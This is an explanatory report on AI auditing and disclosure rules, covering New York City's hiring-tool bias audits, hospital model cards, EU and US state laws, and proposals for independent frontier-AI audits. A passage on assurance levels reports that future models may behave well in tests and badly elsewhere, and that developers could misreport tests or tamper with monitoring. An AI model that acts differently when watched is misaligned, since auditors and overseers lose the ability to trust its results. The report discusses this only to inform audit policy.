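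The parties hold reports containing Upstart's exact ratios, but they must keep those reports confidential even after the agreement ends. If a court or regulator demands a report, the party holding it must warn the others and cooperate with their efforts to limit its disclosure. An auditor who measured a ratio of 0.86 for Black applicants today could not tell from the public reports whether the disparity had grown or shrunk since 2021.

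## What happened when law required publication or audits

Upstart could keep its exact approval ratios confidential because no law required it to publish them. New York City has required some employers to publish similar ratios for their hiring tools since July 2023. Other laws require model cards for hospital software, technical files for European regulators, or yearly audits of the largest AI developers. Most of these laws are too new to have produced results, so most of the evidence about what a legal requirement adds comes from the New York law.

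### New York City's bias audits

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

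The employer hires an auditor who has no financial stake in the company or the result. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so the audit covers groups such as Black women, whom the pymetrics auditors did not consider separately. The employer posts a summary on its own website, and the city keeps no central collection of these summaries.

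The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows 0.67 may keep using the tool under this law, although federal discrimination law still applies. An employer that skips the audit, the summary or the notice risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool meets that standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

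The law applies to the résumé tool because the client relies on its score alone. It would not apply to the same model if the client told its recruiters to give the score and an applicant's years of experience equal weight. The client judges for itself whether the law applies, and a rejected applicant has no formal way to challenge that judgment.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers used this freedom. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

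The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look, or commissioned one and kept it private. Outsiders can therefore count only the employers that comply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

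Consumer Reports, a non-profit, wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York. Most of the sample came from employers that hire Cornell University students, so the results may differ for warehouse or retail work.

### Why an employer might pay for an audit and hide it

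Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for one continuing violation at $547,500 a year. If the city caught one hidden audit in twenty and always imposed that maximum, hiding an audit would cost an employer about $27,000 a year on average. If publishing a ratio of 0.67 raised the chance of a $1 million discrimination settlement by three percentage points, publishing would cost $30,000 on average. Under these assumptions, the employer would save money by staying silent. The real chance of being caught has probably been far below one in twenty.

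Some evidence suggests that employers reason this way. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and did not answer when they contacted it.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors in the companion interviews said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the rule. Employers with bad results may be keeping them private. The employers in the sample may instead have had better tools, which Wright and colleagues think is unlikely but cannot rule out.

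### What the published audits contain

A year later, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) built a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*, gathering every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The team spent hundreds of hours finding and processing 44 reports, which contained 116 audits from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

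In the later study, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That looks worse than the earlier result, but the two may be consistent, because each audit contains many ratios and the nine low ones in the earlier study could have come from as many as nine of its 13 reports.

These reports are more useful to a later auditor than model cards because they usually give selection or scoring rates for each group, which cards rarely do. But a reader often can't tell whose applicants the rates describe. The law lets employers pool their data if they use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on HireVue tools, seemed to repeat results from the same analyses.

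If an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. The rules give little guidance on what such data should look like. In two audits, the test data could not show how the tool treats people. In one, the auditor had a computer generate random scores for imaginary applicants. In the other, the data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

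The required measure can also miss a disparity. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose that 102 of the résumé tool's 200 male applicants and 88 of its 180 female applicants scored above it. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is then 0.96, but it is 0.67 at the cut-off the client actually used.

Missing information about applicants was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were successful, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between:

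s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower figure assumes that all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group and failed, and the upper figure assumes that they all belonged to it and succeeded. Suppose that 40 more people had applied to the résumé tool's client without stating their sex. The women's rate could be from 36/220 to 76/220, or 16% to 35%. The ratio of that rate to the men's 30% could be as low as 0.55 or as high as 1.15.

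On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because unidentified applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed these applicants were divided among the groups like everyone else, the share fell to 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it lacked the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants.

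The law also does little to preserve the record. Some employers and auditors replaced the 2023 audit with the 2024 one at the same web address. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a ratio had changed because of changes to the tool, different applicants or both. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, though the law requires disclosure of that date. They recommend that employers send each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish it and keep the old ones.

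### Getting data from vendors

Employers must commission the audits, but vendors often hold the data. New York City has authority over employers in the city but little over software companies based elsewhere. In the companion interviews, auditors named vendors as one of their biggest obstacles. Some vendors refused to release data about proprietary systems, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers blocked other requests. One auditor got the necessary data only by pressing the vendor aggressively. Others had to use a connection that gave them access to only a limited part of the records.

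Some employers also gave the auditor very little data and shared the rest only after the first results showed a problem. Others had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed that this made bias impossible. Auditors sometimes guessed applicants' race from their names, although the city's rules forbid it.

Cen and Alur point out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the tool and what evidence to collect. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so thin that a dishonest colleague could pick the rows that gave excellent results. The New York law gave auditors no rights against the vendor comparable to those in Relman Colfax's contract with Upstart.

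### How the city enforced the law

DCWP mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 line, and according to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

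DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data, and how companies posted results. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP had therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply, and a company that published nothing ran little risk of being caught by the review. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency that relies on complaints and published audits would see hardly any evidence of violations by employers that publish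 nothing.

DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to find out why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it had this power but rarely used it.

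Enforcement may now get tougher. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. DCWP also has a larger budget and a new research division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Such a list would help a later auditor, but an employer could still decide that the law covers none of the tools on it.

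### Model cards for hospital software

In health care, the federal government made disclosure a condition of certification. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all general hospitals outside the federal system use certified software, so a large vendor effectively needs it.

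In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which made model cards a condition of certification for software with predictive tools. The requirement took effect a year later. A card must describe the tool's intended use, the patients it is for, its known risks, its training data and any external validation. Vendors give the cards to hospitals and other users, not to the public. A patient's lawyer would therefore have no better access to a card than to the information sheet on Epic's sepsis model.

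In December 2025, ONC proposed ending the model card requirement. The change is part of a proposed rule (HTI-5) that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one that requires model cards. According to ONC's fact sheet on the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the general aim is to cut costs for software developers and health care providers.

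The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the change in a letter that quotes ONC's reasons for it. ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one. It also said that the expected benefits had not appeared, that competitors outside the certification scheme had no such duty, and that removing the burden would encourage innovation.

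California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied that hospitals want more information. In 2022 his office began asking them how they dealt with racial bias in the software they buy. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was fair and could not see how it worked. Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

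This is evidence that people want transparency, but not that they use the cards. The coalition surveyed its own members, and people who call transparency important may never open a card. The hospitals' complaints are good evidence that voluntary disclosure had left them poorly informed, but his office began collecting them before the cards existed, so they can't show that the cards helped. ONC proposed the change less than a year after the requirement took effect, so the lack of published studies is weak support for its argument. Vendors could probably settle whether people use the cards by counting how often they open them in the software.

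How often doctors open a card is also a poor measure of its value to an audit. A hospital's purchasing team might read it once before signing a contract, and an auditor might do the same years later. Federal law requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and Bonta said that without the cards, hospitals would have to get that information from vendors in some other way.

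ONC's fact sheet still presents the removal as a proposal. The requirement remains law unless a final rule ends it.

### European files for regulators and summaries for the public

The EU's AI Act draws a sharper line between the records a company must keep and those it must publish. Tools for hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions mostly count as "high-risk" systems under the Act. The company that puts such a system on the market has one set of duties, and the developer of a general-purpose model has another:

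| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Technical file on a high-risk system, including its design, data, tests and versions | Regulators, on request |
| Logs of a high-risk system's operation | The companies that supply and use it; regulators, on request |
| Entry in an EU database of high-risk systems | The public, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration |
| Technical file on a general-purpose model | The European Commission, on request |
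| Guide to a general-purpose model's abilities and limits | Companies that build products on it |
| Summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | The public |

The technical file on a high-risk system would answer many of an auditor's questions about the résumé tool, and the vendor must keep it for ten years. But journalists and academics have no right to see it. The tool's client has to keep the logs for only six months, unless other law requires longer, so it might lawfully have deleted them before the rejected woman complained.

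The Act also does not require an independent audit of most high-risk systems. For hiring and credit tools, the supplier checks its own system against the requirements and declares that it complies. A regulator can later ask for the file, the training data and, in some circumstances, the source code. That is much more than New York's auditors could demand, but a regulator has to choose to ask for it.

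These duties have not yet produced evidence about high-risk systems because the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover.

The rules for general-purpose models came first, with developers' documentation duties starting in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it.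 If the résumé tool runs on a general-purpose model, an evaluation might reveal something about that model, but it would not cover the vendor's product or the client's cut-off.

### The newer state laws

The newest US state laws on audits mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with the most computing power. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to a state agency. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

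SB 53 requires large developers to say how far they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require an independent audit. Some of its provisions would still help a later auditor. A developer that removes trade secrets from a published document must describe what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. When it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Zhu found that developers often failed to announce such changes, so a future count of unannounced changes could show whether this duty makes a difference.

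Illinois went further in 2026. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026), the state's SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. New York's hiring law left the auditor's access and the keeping of results largely to the parties. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the bill, and its account describes the law's requirements, not completed audits.

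Two other states, California and Virginia, have focused first on the auditors. California's SB 813 tells a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia asked a legislative commission to study a licensing system. Registration could have helped in New York, where some employers treated another department of their own company as the independent auditor. But it could also discourage outsiders such as ProPublica's reporters if the state defined an audit broadly enough to include their work.

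These laws would not cover the vendor of the résumé tool unless it also developed one of the largest models. Separately, Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and state law now expressly bans discriminatory uses, according to the National Law Review (2026). A rejected applicant can learn from the notice that AI was used and ask about it, but the notice contains no test results.

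Colorado's AI Act was closer to the résumé tool example. As passed in 2024, it required developers of systems used in consequential decisions to tell deployers about their training data, tests and known limits. Deployers had to assess each system's effects every year and keep the assessments for at least three years. They could do the assessments themselves, so the Act did not require independent audits either. The attorney general could, however, demand the documents. Lawmakers later delayed the start from February to June 30, 2026. Even on that timetable, the Act would have been in force for only about five months by the start of December 2026.

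### What before-and-after comparisons can show

The New York law clearly led employers to publish audits. Within a month of the law taking effect, Wright and colleagues had found 19, five of them from vendors that the law did not cover. Some companies, such as pymetrics' clients, might have published a bias test anyway, but the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected all referred to the law. The vendors' reports suggest that placing a duty on customers can lead suppliers to disclose information, at least when their results are good.

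It is much harder to tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. Few employers published ratios before July 2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. A trend in the ratios published since then could also mislead, because employers with low ratios may stop publishing. For example, if four employers publish ratios of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.70, the average is 0.83. If the last two publish nothing the next year, the average rises to 0.93 even though no tool has changed.

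An employer can also comply by no longer using the tool for jobs in New York City, and one told Wright and colleagues that it had done so. Whether the tool was biased or fair, human recruiters would then make the decisions, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

A better study would measure hiring outcomes at employers with offices both inside and outside the city, comparing each group's selection rates in the two places before and after July 2023. Researchers would need the employers' internal records, including those of employers that say the law does not apply to them. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city to conduct its own study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

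In health care, too, an improvement that coincides with a disclosure rule may not have been caused by it. Hospitals were using Epic's improved sepsis model when the model card rule took effect, but Epic had released the model before ONC proposed the rule. If ONC does remove the requirement, researchers could learn more by tracking which vendors keep supplying the cards and which parts they drop first.

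## The arguments for voluntary and for mandatory disclosure

ONC wants to drop its model card requirement partly to spare software companies the expense. California's attorney general wants to keep it because hospitals would otherwise depend on what vendors choose to tell them. Businesses, unions and campaigners made many of the same arguments in 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI companies to account. In *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of the report that followed, NTIA favoured a mix of internal and independent evaluations and thought independent ones might be necessary for the riskiest systems.

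The parties often discuss several duties at once. A law can require a company to publish information, to assess its own system and keep the results, or to give an outside auditor access. BSA, a trade group for software companies, supported requiring developers and deployers to carry out their own impact assessments. Other business groups opposed any duty. The Developers Alliance, for example, wrote that "AI accountability measures should be voluntary, and risk should be self-assessed".

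### Are the standards ready?

The HR Policy Association, which represents personnel executives at large employers, opposed mandatory outside audits of hiring tools for now. It argued that there were no agreed, mature standards yet for measuring their bias and fairness. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) quotes a similar comment from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a group of health insurers, which called outside audits "immature as a mechanism to detect or mitigate adverse bias".

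The COMPAS dispute shows why a law requiring fairness audits should name the measure. If a law had required only a "fairness audit", Northpointe could have chosen the measure its score passed. In hiring, the argument for naming a measure will become stronger if the EEOC withdraws the four-fifths rule, which gave pymetrics' auditors a fixed criterion.

Trade groups used the same argument against SB 315, the Illinois law that requires yearly audits of the most advanced models. *Show Your Work*, a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress called the requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or accepted safety standards. The centre, which supports the law, replied that the audit duty starts only in 2028. It expects the law to create demand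 for auditors and methods before then.

Waiting for standards to mature may take a long time, because few people will develop audit methods that nobody pays for. Protofect, another commenter, told NTIA that companies had few incentives to commission external audits unless the law or their clients demanded them. But New York City's hiring law shows that demand can also produce poor audits. Lawmakers who want useful audits therefore have to decide what auditors will measure and what data they can access, as well as when the requirement takes effect.

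### What audits cost

The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Known contracts suggest this is about right. Pymetrics paid roughly $104,000 for an audit of one narrow promise, and Upstart agreed to pay up to $1.75 million for about two years of monitoring.

Fixed costs burden small companies most. A $100,000 audit takes 5% of the annual revenue of a vendor with $2 million in sales, but only 0.05% for a vendor with $200 million. A uniform requirement could therefore drive out small vendors and leave buyers with fewer tools.

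The Certification Working Group replied that audits cost little compared with developing an AI system. This argument is more convincing for a company that trains large models than for a start-up that builds on one. Protofect suggested tiered audits, so that simpler or less risky products would need less work.

Companies could also share some of the expense. Hugging Face told NTIA that the main costs were technical and legal expertise, knowledge of the setting in which people use the system, test data and computing power. If one standards board designed a test for résumé tools, each vendor would no longer have to pay lawyers and statisticians to design one, but it would still have to pay someone to run the test on its own tool.

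### Trade secrets and personal data

The HR Policy Association also warned that mandatory audits might violate intellectual property rights. Companies have more reason to fear publication than an audit by someone bound to secrecy, because publication lets rivals see their methods. Personal data raise a similar problem, since an applicant log can identify people even after the employer removes their names.

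OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, proposed "structured transparency", in which auditors get answers to specific questions without receiving the underlying data. For example, an auditor could get the résumé tool's selection rates without seeing any résumés. As with zero-knowledge proofs, the auditor would miss any problem that nobody thought to ask about.

Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses these examples to argue that AI companies could give independent auditors similar access.

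### Habits that spread without a law

Supporters of voluntary disclosure also expect good practice to spread by example. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted policymakers to encourage and recognise companies' good-faith efforts. Model cards and the FactSheets that vendors fill in for local governments became common without a law requiring them.

Voluntary practice can also show lawmakers what is feasible. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, and the AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard for such agreements, AEF-1. AEF-1 covers matters such as who the evaluator is, what access they had and what they may publish. A legislature could later require terms like these.

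But voluntary disclosure spreads only among companies that want to adopt it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a responsible developer pays for an audit, while a careless one can make similar claims more cheaply. Unless buyers can tell the two apart, the careless developer has an advantage.

### Why others want a legal duty

The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, told NTIA that voluntary evaluations were not enough and that audits should be mandatory. Many of the people AI systems assess are workers or job applicants, who cannot refuse to buy a tool whose developer hides its test results. A company that pays for an audit usually wants a good result, and the law professor who submitted the Farley comment thought that market pressure, if it had any effect, would probably favour lax audits.

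Developers also choose which facts to publish. In the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, far more developers published capability results than risk results. A law could require them to publish both.

Another argument for mandatory disclosure is that buyers cannot compare reports that measure different things. Suppose one résumé vendor reports 93% accuracy on software engineers, and another reports an impact ratio of 0.88 for nurses. Both figures may be correct, but an employer could not use them to decide which tool was fairer. If a law required both vendors to report selection rates for the same jobs at the same cut-off, the employer could compare the two tools directly.

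Critics of uniform reporting reply that companies will work towards whatever measure the law requires. Brundage and colleagues describe this risk as Goodhart's law, the tendency for people to improve a measure without improving what it was meant to track. The measure New York requires can miss a disparity at the cut-off an employer actually uses. A common measure therefore helps most if auditors may also run tests the company did not expect.

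Voluntary commitments can also lapse. Some developers have stopped filling in the Transparency Index's reports, and others have weakened their safety frameworks without announcing it. A legal duty is harder to abandon, although ONC's proposal shows that governments can withdraw duties too.

OpenAI's position seems to have shifted. It told NTIA that voluntary commitments should suffice on issues such as pre-release testing. According to the NYU Stern centre, it and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois audit law in 2026. The two companies may now think audits are worthwhile, or they may prefer a rule that their rivals must follow too. Large companies can also bear the cost of audits more easily than small ones.

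Some campaigners distrust audits altogether. Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that relying mainly on audits tends to strengthen the largest companies, burden small businesses and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They were especially critical of audits that companies conduct themselves or hire contractors to conduct. On this view, a law requiring companies to hire auditors leaves too much of the process to industry.

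### Disclose an audit or admit there was none

The accounting firm PwC proposed something between a voluntary scheme and a mandatory audit. It told NTIA that companies should have to disclose any outside assurance they had obtained or give "an explanation that no AI accountability work has been performed". Regulators in other fields call this kind of rule "comply or explain". PwC sells assurance services, so it would probably gain customers from such a rule.

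Under this proposal, the résumé vendor could still decline an audit, but it would have to say so. In Dye's model, companies with bad results can hide among those with no results. A truthful statement that nobody had examined the tool would separate the two groups. It would also have helped the researchers in New York, who could not tell why most employers had published no audit.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Someone must check the statements, because a false "no audit" would hide a bad result as effectively as silence. A company could also satisfy the rule with a shallow audit unless it had to report the audit's scope, the auditor's access and who paid. PwC's wording does not require a company to explain why it had no audit, though lawmakers could add that.

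### Access instead of publication

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot by itself give people justified trust in the most advanced AI systems. Some details should stay secret because they would help attackers get around a model's safeguards. Others need an expert to interpret them. Readers of a published test report also cannot tell whether the company softened or left out bad results.

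Brundage and colleagues expect published information to become less useful over time. Companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where outsiders cannot test them. Future models may also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, which would mislead an auditor who sees only their answers. They therefore want outside experts to examine confidential material and publish a conclusion.

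The paper has dozens of co-authors, and several work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, such as Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Miles Brundage formerly worked on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a kind of think tank that does not mainly aim to perform audits itself, although it plans some pilot projects. Most of these organisations would have more work if companies accepted the paper's argument, though that does not make the argument wrong.

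### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" can describe a few weeks of queries or several years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor simply believed:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of black-box access to one system, with some internal information | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000–$600,000 |
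| AAL-2, moderate | Several months of grey-box access, with internal safety documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
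| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by separate teams, including tests of the hardware and surprise visits | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer says that it ran 200 safety tests and reported them all correctly, but it misreported 10. At AAL-1, the auditor would run some tests of their own but would largely accept the developer's account of the 200. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the 200. With a sample of 20, the auditor would miss all 10 misreported tests about a third of the time if they chose at random, and every time if the developer could steer them towards correctly reported tests.

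An AAL-3 auditor could watch the tests as the developer ran them, and so would probably catch false reports. But the developer could still tamper with the monitoring or train a model in secret. AAL-4 is meant to rule out both. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the checks countries use to verify arms control treaties.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible without more research. They describe their cost figures as loose and very uncertain estimates.

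The levels apply to developers of frontier models, and Brundage and colleagues leave aside companies that only build on those models. The résumé tool's vendor would need a separate audit, but an auditor could use the same idea. The auditor might report, for example, that they checked the selection rates against the client's log but relied on the client's word that the log was complete.

### What readers would still have to believe

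Under this plan, the company's board would receive the full audit report, and in some cases a regulator would too. The company could publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it was fair. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor rather than the company.

That trust depends on the auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and the companies they audit, and an official body to inspect auditors' work. They also warn that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor.

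Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed another form of confidential access in September 2026. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies. Those at Anthropic would see about as much as its own risk teams do and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

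In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports several objections to this plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, said that auditors with a million documents can achieve as little as auditors with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also feared that auditors who shared an office and Friday drinks with employees would find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expected decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

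Chiodo's points are in some tension, because auditors learn more when they can talk to staff freely, but regular contact may also make them less critical. Rotating auditors or keeping their offices elsewhere would reduce that risk, but the auditors would learn somewhat less.

Confidential access can also leave the next auditor with nothing. Upstart's monitor measured exact approval ratios, but the agreement keeps them secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their methods and evidence in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the work. These records would help only if the company kept them and let the next auditor see them. Public claims remain useful because an auditor needs a dated statement to test, such as Epic's sepsis figures.

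### The White House commitments

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The administration calls AI "super intelligence." The government's later statements list SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

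1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The controls should also prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
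4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. In October, the government's AI task force told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

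The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the task force met the companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists as follows:

| Deadline | What each company committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
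| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The last commitment is the weakest because the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

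### What the accord leaves undefined

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies may hire them a month before the minimum standards exist, so an auditor could start work without settled criteria. Each company will write its own internal standards, so a company with modest standards could pass more easily than one with strict standards.

The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai points out (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). An evaluator might assess controls it helped design, or agree to leave the main risks out of its scope. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and a requirement for accredited assessors would favour firms like hers. But the omissions are real, and some New York employers have already stretched the meaning of "independent".

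Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the December statement does not define the "critical areas" the controls must cover, and that companies face no clear penalty for missing a deadline. In Mascellino's account of the four layers, the auditor reports to the board committee, with no duty to publish anything, so journalists, customers and later auditors might learn only that an audit took place.

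The risks named in the accord also differ greatly from those involved in most consequential decisions. An auditor could confirm that a general-purpose model does not break into other computers and still not know whether a hiring tool built on that model treats women fairly.

### Who supports the accord and who objects

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball quotes him in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as saying that the models are very complex and hard for someone from outside to get into. Brundage and colleagues start from much the same fact but conclude that companies should give outside experts more access.

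Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, presented the accord as only a first step by the companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected self-regulation. He said only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company ignored them. If the report is right, the accord's internal layers may fail when a company is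 in a hurry, and the external auditor will matter more.

### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would make some of these duties compulsory. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the July version set duties by the size of the developer. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.

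According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the framework would cover how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft, responds to incidents and decides when to use or release a model. The yearly audit would check compliance.

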